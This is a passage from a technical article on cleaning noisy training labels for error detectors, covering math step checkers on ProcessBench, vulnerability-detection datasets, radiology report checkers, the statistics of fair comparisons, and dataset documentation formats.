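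If each continuation independently has a chance *q* of reaching the right answer, the chance of a "clean" label is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁸.

A step's soundness affects its label only through *q*. If a model recovers from a faulty step 30% of the time, that step gets a "clean" label 94% of the time. If only 2% of continuations succeed after a sound step because the problem is hard, that step gets an "error" label 85% of the time. The wrong labels from sampling should therefore be mostly "clean" on easy problems and include many "error" labels on hard ones.

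### ProcessBench and its "F1"

The usual test for step checkers is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K (school level), MATH (competition level), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

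A checker has to name the first faulty step or declare the whole solution sound. Later steps don't count, because it is debatable whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number is itself an error. The benchmark measures accuracy on faulty solutions (the share in which the checker finds the exact first error) and accuracy on sound solutions (the share it passes without flagging any step). Its "F1" is the harmonic mean of the two:

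2 × faulty accuracy × sound accuracy / (faulty accuracy + sound accuracy).

This F1 combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones, rather than precision with recall. Accuracy on faulty solutions is close to recall but stricter, because a checker gets no credit for flagging the wrong step. Accuracy on sound solutions is one minus the false-positive rate for whole solutions. High accuracy here is also hard to achieve, since a checker that independently flags 5% of sound steps would pass only 63% of sound nine-step solutions.

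The "F1" reported here is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on sound ones. Neither accuracy depends on how common errors are, so a checker with a high "F1" can still have low precision. One of the best small checkers finds 72.0% of the errors in GSM8K and passes 96.4% of the sound solutions, for an "F1" of 82.4. If 200 of 10,000 similar solutions contained errors, it would find about 144 of them and raise about 353 false alarms. Its precision would be 29%, and its ordinary F1 would be only 41 on the same scale.

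The annotations also show that a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with the right final answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

### Sampled, judged and human labels

Alibaba's Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, also used it to compare ways of labelling training data. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions by sampling, then had a large language model judge the steps of the same solutions. They also trained a checker on about 264,000 examples from PRM800K, a public dataset with human labels. The two accuracies in the table are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

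| Source of labels | Training examples | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on sound solutions | Average "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 31% | 65% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 31% | 97% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best result with less than a third as many examples, even though they covered only problems from MATH. The checker trained on them found more errors and raised fewer false alarms than the one trained on sampled labels.

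The judge's labels didn't raise the average share of errors found, so the improvement over sampling came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy on faulty solutions fell from 62% to 44% on the easy problems in GSM8K but rose from 13% to 25% on the hard ones in OlympiadBench. Accuracy on sound OlympiadBench solutions rose from 41% to 97%. Sampling may have labeled many sound steps in hard problems as errors, which would explain the low starting figure.

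A stricter sampling rule lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as clean. The score was 40.2 when one or two were enough and fell steadily to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed. A stricter rule removes some wrong "clean" labels but presumably adds even more wrong "error" labels.

### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

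The Qwen team then combined sampling with the judge in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if both methods agree on where the error is. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, since sampling accepts a faulty step when a continuation repairs it and a judge does so when it misses the mistake.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller run | 860,000 examples, score 40.1 | 350,000 examples, score 46.3 |
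| Larger run | 3 million examples, score 40.2 | 1.5 million examples, score 66.5 |

In the smaller run, the filtered set beat the full set with sampled labels but only matched the full set with the judge's labels (46.5). A developer who already had the judge's labels would therefore have gained little from filtering except shorter training.

The larger run is much stronger evidence for filtering. Without a filter, 3.5 times as many examples raised the score by only 0.1 points. With the filter, 4.3 times as many raised it by 20 points. Systematic mistakes would produce this pattern, because adding more labels of the same kind doesn't average them out. However, the researchers don't report a score for the judge's labels alone on the three million examples, or for a random half of them. Much of the gain may therefore come from the judge rather than from agreement between the two methods.

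They also don't give the two accuracies behind the score of 66.5. The closest comparison is the finished seven-billion-parameter checker, which used the same kind of filter and scored 73.5. It found 63% of errors on average and passed 89% of sound solutions, while the unfiltered checker that scored 40.2 found 32% and passed 56%. Filtering probably improved both accuracies, but something else must account for the seven points between 66.5 and 73.5.

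### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is either "clean" or "error". A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, such as 0.25 if two of the eight succeed. In the larger run, both kinds scored 40.2 before filtering. After filtering, hard labels scored 66.5 and soft labels scored 49.3, even though soft labels preserve more of the sampling results.

The likely reason is that a soft label measures how easily a model can finish the solution. A sound step in a hard problem might get 0.25, while a faulty step that is easy to repair gets 0.75. The consensus filter makes the hard labels more accurate because it checks where the first error is. But a sound step that passes the filter can still have a soft label of 0.25. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the measured share of successes has a standard deviation of 18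 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues think noise hid this difference before filtering. Part of the difference may also come from the loss functions, because they used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

### Why best-of-eight selection hardly changed

Developers have often evaluated step checkers by best-of-eight selection. A model writes eight solutions to each problem, the checker scores them, and the developer counts how often the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer. This test barely distinguished the checkers that ProcessBench clearly separated.

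| Training labels | ProcessBench "F1" | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Consensus, 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7% |
| People, 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Even the jump from 40.2 to 66.5 in the larger run raised the share of right answers only from 65.4% to 67.2%.

One reason is that the checker had little room to improve the results. The most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the checker's choice makes no difference.

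The test also counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning is faulty. A checker that notices the fault and picks another solution gains nothing if the new answer is also right, and loses if it is wrong. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the checker trained on human labels found the first error in 38% on average, compared with 22% for the checker trained on sampled labels. Sampled labels instead teach a checker to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, which is almost exactly what best-of-eight selection rewards.

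Several published checkers seem to rely heavily on the final answer. Four of the eleven that the Qwen team examined gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions.

### Correcting labels without removing solutions

Xie and colleagues kept all 128,000 solutions in their training set, about a million steps, and corrected the labels in two stages. First, a language model checked the continuations that had reached the right answer for explicit corrections of the step being labelled. Continuations containing such a correction then counted as failures. In the example above, a continuation that factored 481 would no longer give step 3 a "clean" label.

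In the second stage, the researchers trained a checker on the corrected labels and used it to score every step again. Where the score differed from the label by more than 0.3, they replaced the label with the score and retrained. They repeated this with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.1. This stage can also correct "error" labels on sound steps, but it works only if the checker is usually right when its score is far from the label.

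| Training labels | GSM8K, faulty | GSM8K, sound | Average of four sets, faulty | Average of four sets, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 33.2% | 92.7% | 20% | 71% |
| After the first stage | 55.6% | 94.5% | 35% | 72% |
| After both stages | 65.5% | 95.1% | 47% | 74% |

This is the clearest evidence that cleaning labels can mainly raise recall. The final checker found almost twice as many of the errors in GSM8K and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Because both results improved, there is no trade-off and so no break-even ratio to calculate. A change of threshold alone can't explain the result, since flagging more steps would have lowered accuracy on sound solutions.

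The average "F1" rose from 30.4 to 44.3 and then to 57.4. (The middle figure should be about 47, judging by the accuracies reported with it.)

The first stage had a large effect even though it raised the share of correct labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, measured on steps that people had labelled. It could only turn successes into failures, so every label it changed went from "clean" to "error". When label changes all go in one direction, they can affect a checker more than the small gain in overall accuracy suggests.

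The scores for individual steps, where a high score means "probably correct", changed in the expected directions. The checker trained on sampled labels gave the false claim that 481 is prime a score of 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the first stage and 35.8 after the second. In another problem, the score for a sound conversion from base 3 to base 10 rose from 40.3 to 90.6 and then fell slightly to 89.1. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

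Volume still mattered once the labels were cleaner. With both stages in place, increasing the training set from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions raised the GSM8K score from 57.2 to 77.9.

### A test of one-sided noise

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the only labelling errors are faulty solutions marked "clean". Their checker learns from one label per solution. It gives each successive part of a solution an error score, and training combines these scores into one, with more weight on the highest. The researchers started with 30,000 human-labelled solutions, half of them faulty. They replaced some of the sound solutions with faulty ones but kept the "clean" labels.

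| Share of sound solutions replaced | Average "F1" |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The loss was small, and most of it appeared at 5% replacement. Replacing 20% of the sound solutions leaves about 3,000 of 18,000 faulty solutions, or one in six, labeled "clean". By the earlier threshold derivation, the checker should then start flagging at a true error probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a modest shift.

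Sampled labels could still be harmful despite the result of this test. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, they were wrong on about a third of steps, and these mistakes are concentrated on steps that a model can repair. Jia and colleagues did not target that kind of error when they replaced solutions. One would also expect the checker to have missed more errors, but they report only the combined score for this test, so it isn't clear whether it did.

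In their main experiment, however, sampled step labels were worse than no step labels. They used Math-Shepherd, a public collection of about 445,000 solutions labelled by sampling. A checker trained on its step labels passed 95% of sound solutions on average but found only 18% of errors. They then discarded the step labels and trained their own checker using only whether each final answer was right. It passed 88% of sound solutions and found 28% of errors, which gave it an "F1" of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for the first checker.

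### Why cleaning has the opposite effect here

Filtering affects math checkers and vulnerability detectors differently mostly because their training data is mislabelled in opposite ways. D2A has many clean files labelled "vulnerable", while sampling often labels faulty reasoning steps "clean".

Accuracy on sound solutions also improved, which the direction of the mistakes alone doesn't explain. If the mistakes had been random within each class, correcting them would mostly have moved the threshold, and the checker would have found more errors but also raised more false alarms. But sampling errors depend on the step and the problem, so removing them can teach the checker to distinguish a sound step from a faulty one that is easy to repair, which changing the threshold can't do.

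Sampling also produces both kinds of labelling mistake, in proportions that depend on problem difficulty. The Qwen team's unfiltered checker passed 90% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 28% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. The lower figure suggests that many "error" labels on hard problems were wrong, so better labels could reduce false alarms there. An audit that mixed easy and hard problems could miss this, so developers should estimate the two mislabelling rates separately for each level of difficulty.

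The filters also had different information and different amounts of data. The judge read the reasoning in each step, which gave it evidence that sampling did not use. Le and Babar's filter had to learn to recognize vulnerable files from a small number of human labels, and it seems to have been poor at identifying wrong labels. Discarding half of three million examples still leaves 1.5 million, while the OpenSSL detectors had only a few hundred truly vulnerable files to learn from.

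### How checkers score now

The table compares general language models with specialised step checkers on ProcessBench. The accuracies are averages over its four parts.

| Model | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on sound solutions | Average "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, general model (2024) | 82% | 95% | 87.9 |
| Qwen step checker, 72 billion parameters (2025) | 71% | 87% | 78.3 |
| Qwen step checker, 7 billion parameters (2025) | 63% | 89% | 73.5 |
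| GPT-4o, general model (2024) | 54% | 73% | 61.9 |
| Xie and colleagues' step checker, 7 billion parameters (2026) | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |

The figures for general models are old. *GPRM* (2026), a November paper on a checker that uses its earlier verdicts to judge the next step, still uses o1-mini and GPT-4o as its proprietary comparisons. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these scores probably understate how well a general model can now find errors.

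Newer checkers don't necessarily score higher, partly because many of their developers are trying to use fewer or cheaper labels. *SCAN*, which corrects sampled labels using the labelling model's confidence, reports an increase from 19.9 to 59.1. Jia and colleagues got only 29.1 when they applied the method to Math-Shepherd, so its benefit may depend heavily on the data and the model. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a checker without correctness labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step is right. They report that the checker was up to 15 points more accurate than the same language model acting as a judge, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

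Checkers also have uses beyond scoring well on ProcessBench. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model the chance that each step introduces an error or repairs an earlier one. They report an average improvement over the Qwen checker of 5.6% when their checker guides a search for solutions, and 2.1% when it supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. In those uses, a checker that treats a solution as wrong from its first error onward could reject reasoning that later recovers. ProcessBench would not penalize that checker, because it scores finding the first error and ignores the steps that follow.

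## Testing whether the filter improved the detector

Many of the studies described so far didn't compare the filter with random removal, or trained each version of the model only once, so there is some doubt about what the filter itself achieved. A developer can avoid these gaps by planning the comparison before filtering.

### A comparison that would convince a sceptic

The developer should first set aside two hand-labelled datasets, one for choosing thresholds and one for the final test, and leave both unfiltered. Filtering the test set would remove many of the difficult items, and a detector trained on data selected by the same filter would probably do well on the rest.

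The next step is to train detectors on three sets:

- all the examples
- the filtered set
- a random subset with as many "error" and "clean" labels as the filtered set

The random subset has to contain the same number of each label as the filtered set because a detector trained on fewer "error" labels tends to flag less, whichever ones are removed. If the filtered set produces a better detector than the random subset, the filter is selecting better examples than chance would. Filtering is worthwhile only if the filtered set also produces a better detector than the full set, which it usually did not in the Russian experiments.

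A random subset can be a strong baseline. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models on parts of three multiple-choice datasets, choosing examples by five measures of difficulty. Random subsets often did as well as the chosen ones or better. They also grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters departed from that of the full set. Random subsets stayed closest to the full set's mix, and accuracy tended to be lower the further a subset departed from it (rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90). Size may explain part of this, since very small subsets both depart further and contain less to learn from. The researchers selected examples by difficulty rather than removing wrong labels, but a developer can use the same measurement to check whether a filter has removed too much of one kind of item.

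Each training set needs several runs with different random seeds. In the experiments in *R+R*, one seed's score could be more than one and a half times another's. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per training set:

*n* = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If precision has a standard deviation of two points between runs, detecting a three-point gain takes ten runs of each version. If the standard deviation is one point, three runs are enough. The developer should look at the individual runs as well as the average, because one of the three Greek runs scored nearly eight points below the others, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation.

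### Comparing precision at equal recall

Suppose both detectors from the running example flag items that score above 0.5. At that threshold, filtering seems to have almost doubled precision. The developer then raises the threshold of the detector trained on all the examples until its recall also falls to 82%.

| Training set | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
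| All examples | 0.5 | 180 | 490 | 27% | 90% |
| Filtered | 0.5 | 164 | 147 | 53% | 82% |
| All examples | 0.7 | 164 | 150 | 52% | 82% |

At the higher threshold, the unfiltered detector finds as many errors as the filtered one and raises only three more false alarms. The developer could have achieved almost the same result by raising the threshold instead of removing examples.

If the unfiltered detector had still raised 300 false alarms at that recall, filtering would have improved the detector, regardless of how many false alarms a miss is worth. If it had raised only 100, filtering would have made the detector worse.

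Two precision-recall curves can cross, so a filtered detector may have higher precision than an unfiltered one at 60% recall and lower precision at 90%. The developer should compare the detectors at the recall the application needs. The developer should choose the thresholds on the items set aside for that purpose, because choosing them on the final test would favor whichever detector happened to fit that test. Recall on the final test will then differ slightly between the detectors, and plotting both full curves makes it easier to account for the difference.

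### Moving the balance without new training data

Some detectors write comments instead of giving scores, so they have no threshold to raise. CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found a way to adjust its balance when the model was run. For each piece of code, a search drew 28 samples and chose the critique with the highest value of

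predicted human rating + length setting × number of passages criticised.

A higher length setting favours critiques with more complaints. These catch more bugs but also include more invented or trivial problems. The researchers tried four settings and got four different balances between the two from one trained model.

CriticGPT without the search made fewer spurious complaints than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and it also caught more of the bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's answers. Training improved both results at once, which the length setting could not do. CriticGPT was more cautious than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, and could be less thorough. A developer comparing two critics should therefore adjust them to catch the same share of bugs before counting the spurious complaints.

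Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer spurious complaints than the model alone did, at a similar level of thoroughness.

### VulValidate: one retrained detector, two verdicts

Whether cleaner labels appear to help can depend on the choice of test items. For example, in VulValidate, the audit by Zhang and Chen described earlier, a coding agent rebuilt each program as it was before and after the security fix, worked out how an attacker might trigger the flaw, and ran the attack on both versions. If an attack didn't reach the suspect code, the agent revised the attack and tried again.

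One fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labelled all four vulnerable. The agent found an input that made one of them write past the end of a buffer in the old version but return an error in the new one. The fix had only added debugging messages to the other three. The agent ran those too, found no fault and changed their labels.

To change a label after a failed attack, the agent had to show that the disputed lines had run and that its tools could have detected the flaw, and it had to explain from the source code why the function was not at fault.

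| | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not properly tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Two reviewers then checked 581 randomly chosen decisions without knowing what the agent had decided. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90% to 92% of its confirmations and 93% to 99% of its corrections. They contradicted 12 decisions and found too little evidence for another 24.

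The reviewers wrote the paper and helped write the criteria, so agreement with outsiders also matters. On 92 BigVul functions that Risse's team had labelled, the agent and the team had a kappa of 0.55, the same as the kappa between the two human teams. In 17 of their 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed a function that the team considered secure. The agent counted any real flaw in the function, even if it was not the one the fix was supposed to repair.

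The whole audit cost about $60,000, or $1.67 per function, and took about 20 minutes of agent time per function.

Zhang and Chen next trained five detectors on the corrected data, which left out the undecided functions. When they scored the original detectors against the corrected labels, F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul. Retraining raised F1 against the same labels for four of the five on each dataset.

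The table shows the results for one of them, CodeT5, on BigVul. The smaller test leaves out the functions whose labels the agent had changed from "vulnerable" to "clean".

| Test | Training labels | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 vulnerable functions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With corrected functions | Original | 0.48 | 0.83 | 89 | 0.972 |
| With corrected functions | Corrected | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29 | 0.980 |
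| Without corrected functions | Original | 0.80 | 0.83 | 20 | 0.984 |
| Without corrected functions | Corrected | 0.89 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.985 |

For every 100 vulnerable functions in the larger test, retraining avoids about 61 false alarms and adds 13 misses, so the break-even ratio is about 4.7. In the smaller test, it avoids about 11 false alarms and also adds 13 misses, so the ratio is about 0.9. A team that considers a miss as bad as two false alarms would choose the retrained detector on the larger test and the original on the smaller one. For LineVul, another of the five detectors, the ratio falls from about 3.9 on the larger test to 0.45 on the smaller one.

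About four fifths of the false alarms that CodeT5 avoided were on corrected functions. The retrained detector had seen many such functions labelled "clean", and the same agent supplied those labels for both training and testing.

A test should include the corrected functions, but only in the proportion in which they would appear in use. BigVul has more corrected functions than confirmed ones. A detector used to review security patches might be run on a similar mixture. In whole programs, a far smaller proportion of functions would have been edited alongside a security fix, so the smaller test is probably a better guide to how a detector would perform on them.

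On the smaller test, CodeT5's AUC is almost the same before and after retraining, which suggests retraining mainly made it flag less. Raising the original detector's threshold might have worked equally well. But AUC isn't conclusive, because when errors are rare, precision can change a lot while AUC barely changes. Correcting the test labels reduced the original LineVul's precision on BigVul from 91% to 47%, but its AUC only from 0.965 to 0.960. Zhang and Chen don't report precision at equal recall.

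With the corrected functions left out, retraining lowered F1 for four of the five detectors on BigVul but still raised it for four on DiverseVul. DeepDFA had the largest gain on DiverseVul, where its F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.22, but its recall fell from 61% to 30%. It avoided about 20 false alarms for each extra vulnerability it missed.

Each of these results comes from a single training run. CodeT5's 13-point loss of recall is large, but a small difference, such as another detector's 0.007 drop in F1 on the smaller test, may well be due to chance.

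### Duplicates shared by training and test data

A test overstates performance if some of its items are also in the training set, because a model can memorise them. *R+R* measured this effect on VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable functions rather than detects them. Its dataset combined two collections that shared many functions. After the researchers removed repeats within each set, 796 of the 1,615 test examples (49%) also appeared in the training set.

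| Treatment of shared examples | Training examples | Test examples | Repairs that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them (original data) | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% |
| Remove them from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% |
| Remove them from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% |

Each score is an average over six seeds. The model did better when the researchers removed the shared examples from the test set than when they removed them from the training set, probably because the first approach left more training data.

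Duplicates can also make a filter look better than it is. When a developer ranks examples by held-out loss, an example with a copy in another fold tends to have a low loss, because the model has already trained on the copy. The filter will therefore keep more repeated examples than random selection would. If the test set also contains copies of these examples, the filtered set has an unfair advantage over the random subset.

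The developer should remove duplicates before dividing the data, and exact matching won't find them all. *R+R* counted 796 shared examples, then 923 after ignoring the tag that names the type of flaw. Zhang and Chen ignored comments and spacing and found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a non-vulnerable label. Other near copies, such as successive versions of the same file, are harder to match, but putting each project entirely in either the training set or the test set keeps most of them together.

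### Inserted errors and realistic base rates

Inserted errors are quick to produce, and whoever inserts them knows exactly where they are. But they may not resemble accidental errors, and they are usually much more common in a test than errors are when the detector is in use.

In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested models for detecting confusions of left and right in X-ray reports. One test used 1,778 reports, half with an inserted error. The other used 1,804 real reports, 18 of which contained a natural error. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

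| Model | Errors | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Inserted | 98% | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Natural | 22% | 89% | 3% |
| ClinicalBERT | Inserted | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| ClinicalBERT | Natural | 5% | 67% | 14% |

For GPT-4o, the lower base rate explains most of the fall in precision. With the same recall and false-positive rate as on inserted errors, its precision would be only about 32% when 1% of reports contain an error. ClinicalBERT, a smaller model fine-tuned partly on reports in which a program had swapped left and right, also became much more likely to flag a clean report. The origin of the errors is not the only possible reason, because the real reports came from a different branch of the hospital and tended to cover more X-rays each.

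Testing on inserted errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models on ultrasound reports with inserted errors. On test reports that also had inserted errors, Qwen3-14B had a macro-F1 of 0.739 and Baichuan2-13B had 0.608. On 300 reports with natural errors, Qwen fell to 0.713 and Baichuan rose to 0.728. But all 300 reports contained an error, so this test doesn't show how often the models would flag a clean report.

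Revision histories are one source of natural errors. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 radiology reports whose modification records contained real mistakes. But this approach only captures mistakes that somebody noticed, and a detector may have lower recall on the others. McAleese and colleagues note that the natural bugs in their test were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted ones, because a person had already caught them.

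Detectors can help find some of those errors. When contractors used CriticGPT's critiques to review ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of them. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. A developer can ask reviewers to reread every "clean" test item that any detector flagged, without telling them which detector flagged it. Without this review, a detector that finds more of the labellers' mistakes will seem to raise more false alarms.

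### How many real errors a test needs

The test of real X-ray reports contains 18 errors, so each is worth 5.6 points of recall and the test can't measure a five-point fall. GPT-4o found 16 of the 18 errors, so the 95% interval for its recall is 67% to 97%.

The staged radiology checker described earlier has the same problem. The journal version of that study, *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concludes that precision improved without any loss of error detection. The staged system found all 12 errors the single prompt had found, plus two more. But 12 errors are too few to rule out a long-run loss of up to 24% of the errors the single prompt would find.

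When two detectors read the same errors, only the errors on which they disagree provide evidence of a difference in recall. If they disagree on a share *d* of the errors and the developer wants to detect a fall in recall of Δ, the test needs about

7.85 × *d* / Δ²

real errors. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. Suppose filtering makes a detector miss 10% of errors that it used to catch, and catch 5% that it used to miss. Recall falls by five points, the detectors disagree on 15% of errors, and the test needs 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 errors.

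| Errors on which the detectors disagree | Real errors needed | Items to read at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 310 | 16,000 |
| 15% | 470 | 24,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 31,000 |

The 200 errors in the running example would be enough only if the detectors disagreed on about 6% of them. If each detector were tested on a different set of errors, detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 errors per detector. Finding enough errors takes less reading where they are more common. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the overall error rate in radiology reports at 3% to 5% in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, which would roughly halve the numbers in the last column.

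Few developers can read 24,000 items, but they can measure recall and the false-positive rate separately. Several hundred natural errors from revision records give an estimate of recall, and a random sample of ordinary items gives the false-positive rate. With *R* for recall, *F* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*].

The sample of ordinary items also has to be fairly large. If the filtered detector's false-positive rate of 1.5% came from 2,000 clean items, its 95% interval would be about 1.1% to 2.1%, and the precision of 53% could be anywhere from 44% to 61%.

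### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Precision rises, recall falls and the precision-recall curve hardly moves | Filtering mainly shifted the threshold |
| A random subset with the same label counts does as well as the filtered set | The filter's choice of examples makes no difference |
| The gain is smaller than the gap between two seeds | Chance variation between training runs |
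| The gain disappears when relabelled items are left out of the test | The test has too many of the items whose labels the audit changed |
| The score collapses on a new project | The original test shared items or near copies with the training set |
| Precision is close to 100% on a test with equal numbers of faulty and clean items | The base rate is unrealistic, and the errors may be inserted |
| Recall is "unchanged" on a few dozen errors | The test is too small to detect a loss |
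| F1 rises while recall drops sharply | F1 gives a miss less weight than the application does |
| Most of the new misses are of one kind | The filter removed valid examples of a rare error |

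## Recording and justifying the curation choices

A manager, customer or regulator approving a detector can look for these warning signs only if its developer recorded what the filter removed and the effect of removing it. The record can be short. Suppose the developer in the running example has 10,000 labelled training items and tests each detector on 10,000 others, of which 200 contain an error.

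### A curation record for the running example

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and threshold | A language model rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. The filter removed every example rated below 60. |
| Removed, by label | 363 of 690 "error" labels (53%) and 931 of 9,310 "clean" labels (10%) |
| Removed "error" labels, by kind of error | Common kinds: 325 of 640 (51%). Unusual kinds: 38 of 50 (76%). |
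| Audit of "error" labels | 6 of 100 sampled removals had the right label, as did 55 of 100 sampled examples that the filter kept. Among all 38 removals of unusual kinds, 12 were real errors. |
| Audit of "clean" labels | No mistakes in 100 sampled removals or in 100 sampled examples that the filter kept |
| Test result, all examples | 180 hits, 490 false alarms |
| Test result, filtered set | 164 hits, 147 false alarms |
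| Assumed costs | $3 per false alarm and $45 per missed error, estimated by the head of the team that handles the flags |
| Alternatives tried | All examples with a higher decision threshold: 164 hits, 150 false alarms. Random removal of the same number of each label: 164 hits, 210 false alarms. |
| Decision | Use the filtered set, because its total cost is lowest. The lead developer decided this on 12 October 2026. |
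| What would reverse it | A missed error costs more than $64, or more than 2.8% of items contain errors |

A careful reader of this record would probably reject the filter. At the assumed costs, misses and false alarms total $2,370 with the original detector, $2,061 with the one trained on filtered data, and $2,070 with the original detector at a higher threshold. The filter saves only $9 more than raising the threshold, a difference that could easily be chance. It also removed 12 real errors of unusual kinds. The developer could restore those 12 and repeat the comparison, or keep all the examples and raise the threshold.

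The sample sizes in the record also help readers judge how many errors the checks could have missed. Only 100 of the 8,379 remaining "clean" labels were checked, so up to about 310 hidden errors could be left among them.

Suppose the developer had written only "low-quality examples were removed". That could mean examples that were mislabeled, irrelevant or merely difficult. Readers couldn't tell whether the filter had removed mostly "error" labels, which tends to make a detector flag less. They also couldn't tell how many of the removed labels were right, or whether a detector trained on all the data did any worse. The same sentence would describe both the consensus filter that raised a mathematical step checker's score by 26 points and the OpenSSL filter, which removed labels hardly less accurate than those it kept.

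### What existing documentation formats cover

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer in writing. The questions cover known errors and noise, whether the creators cleaned the data or removed any instances, whether they saved the raw data, and whether others can get the cleaning software. Full answers would explain the filtering rule but not its effect on a detector, because a datasheet describes a dataset that people may use for many purposes.

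*Data Cards* (2022) proposes a similar format. Its factual fields include inclusion and exclusion criteria, missing and duplicate items, a breakdown of subgroups, and deviations from the original plan. The deviations could show that a developer changed the filter partway through.

Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a format for describing datasets so that software can read the description. It has fields for a version number and for checksums, which are short codes calculated from the data files. If someone changes a file, its checksum no longer matches. An optional extension has fields for cleaning and annotation, but they take free text, so "low-quality examples were removed" would be a valid entry.

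Many dataset creators leave such documents incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The researchers looked for the section titles, so these figures are weak evidence of how much each section contained.

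*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards. Ten of the 19 standard subsections were each empty in at least 57% of the cards, and only 18% of the cards explained who had produced the source data.

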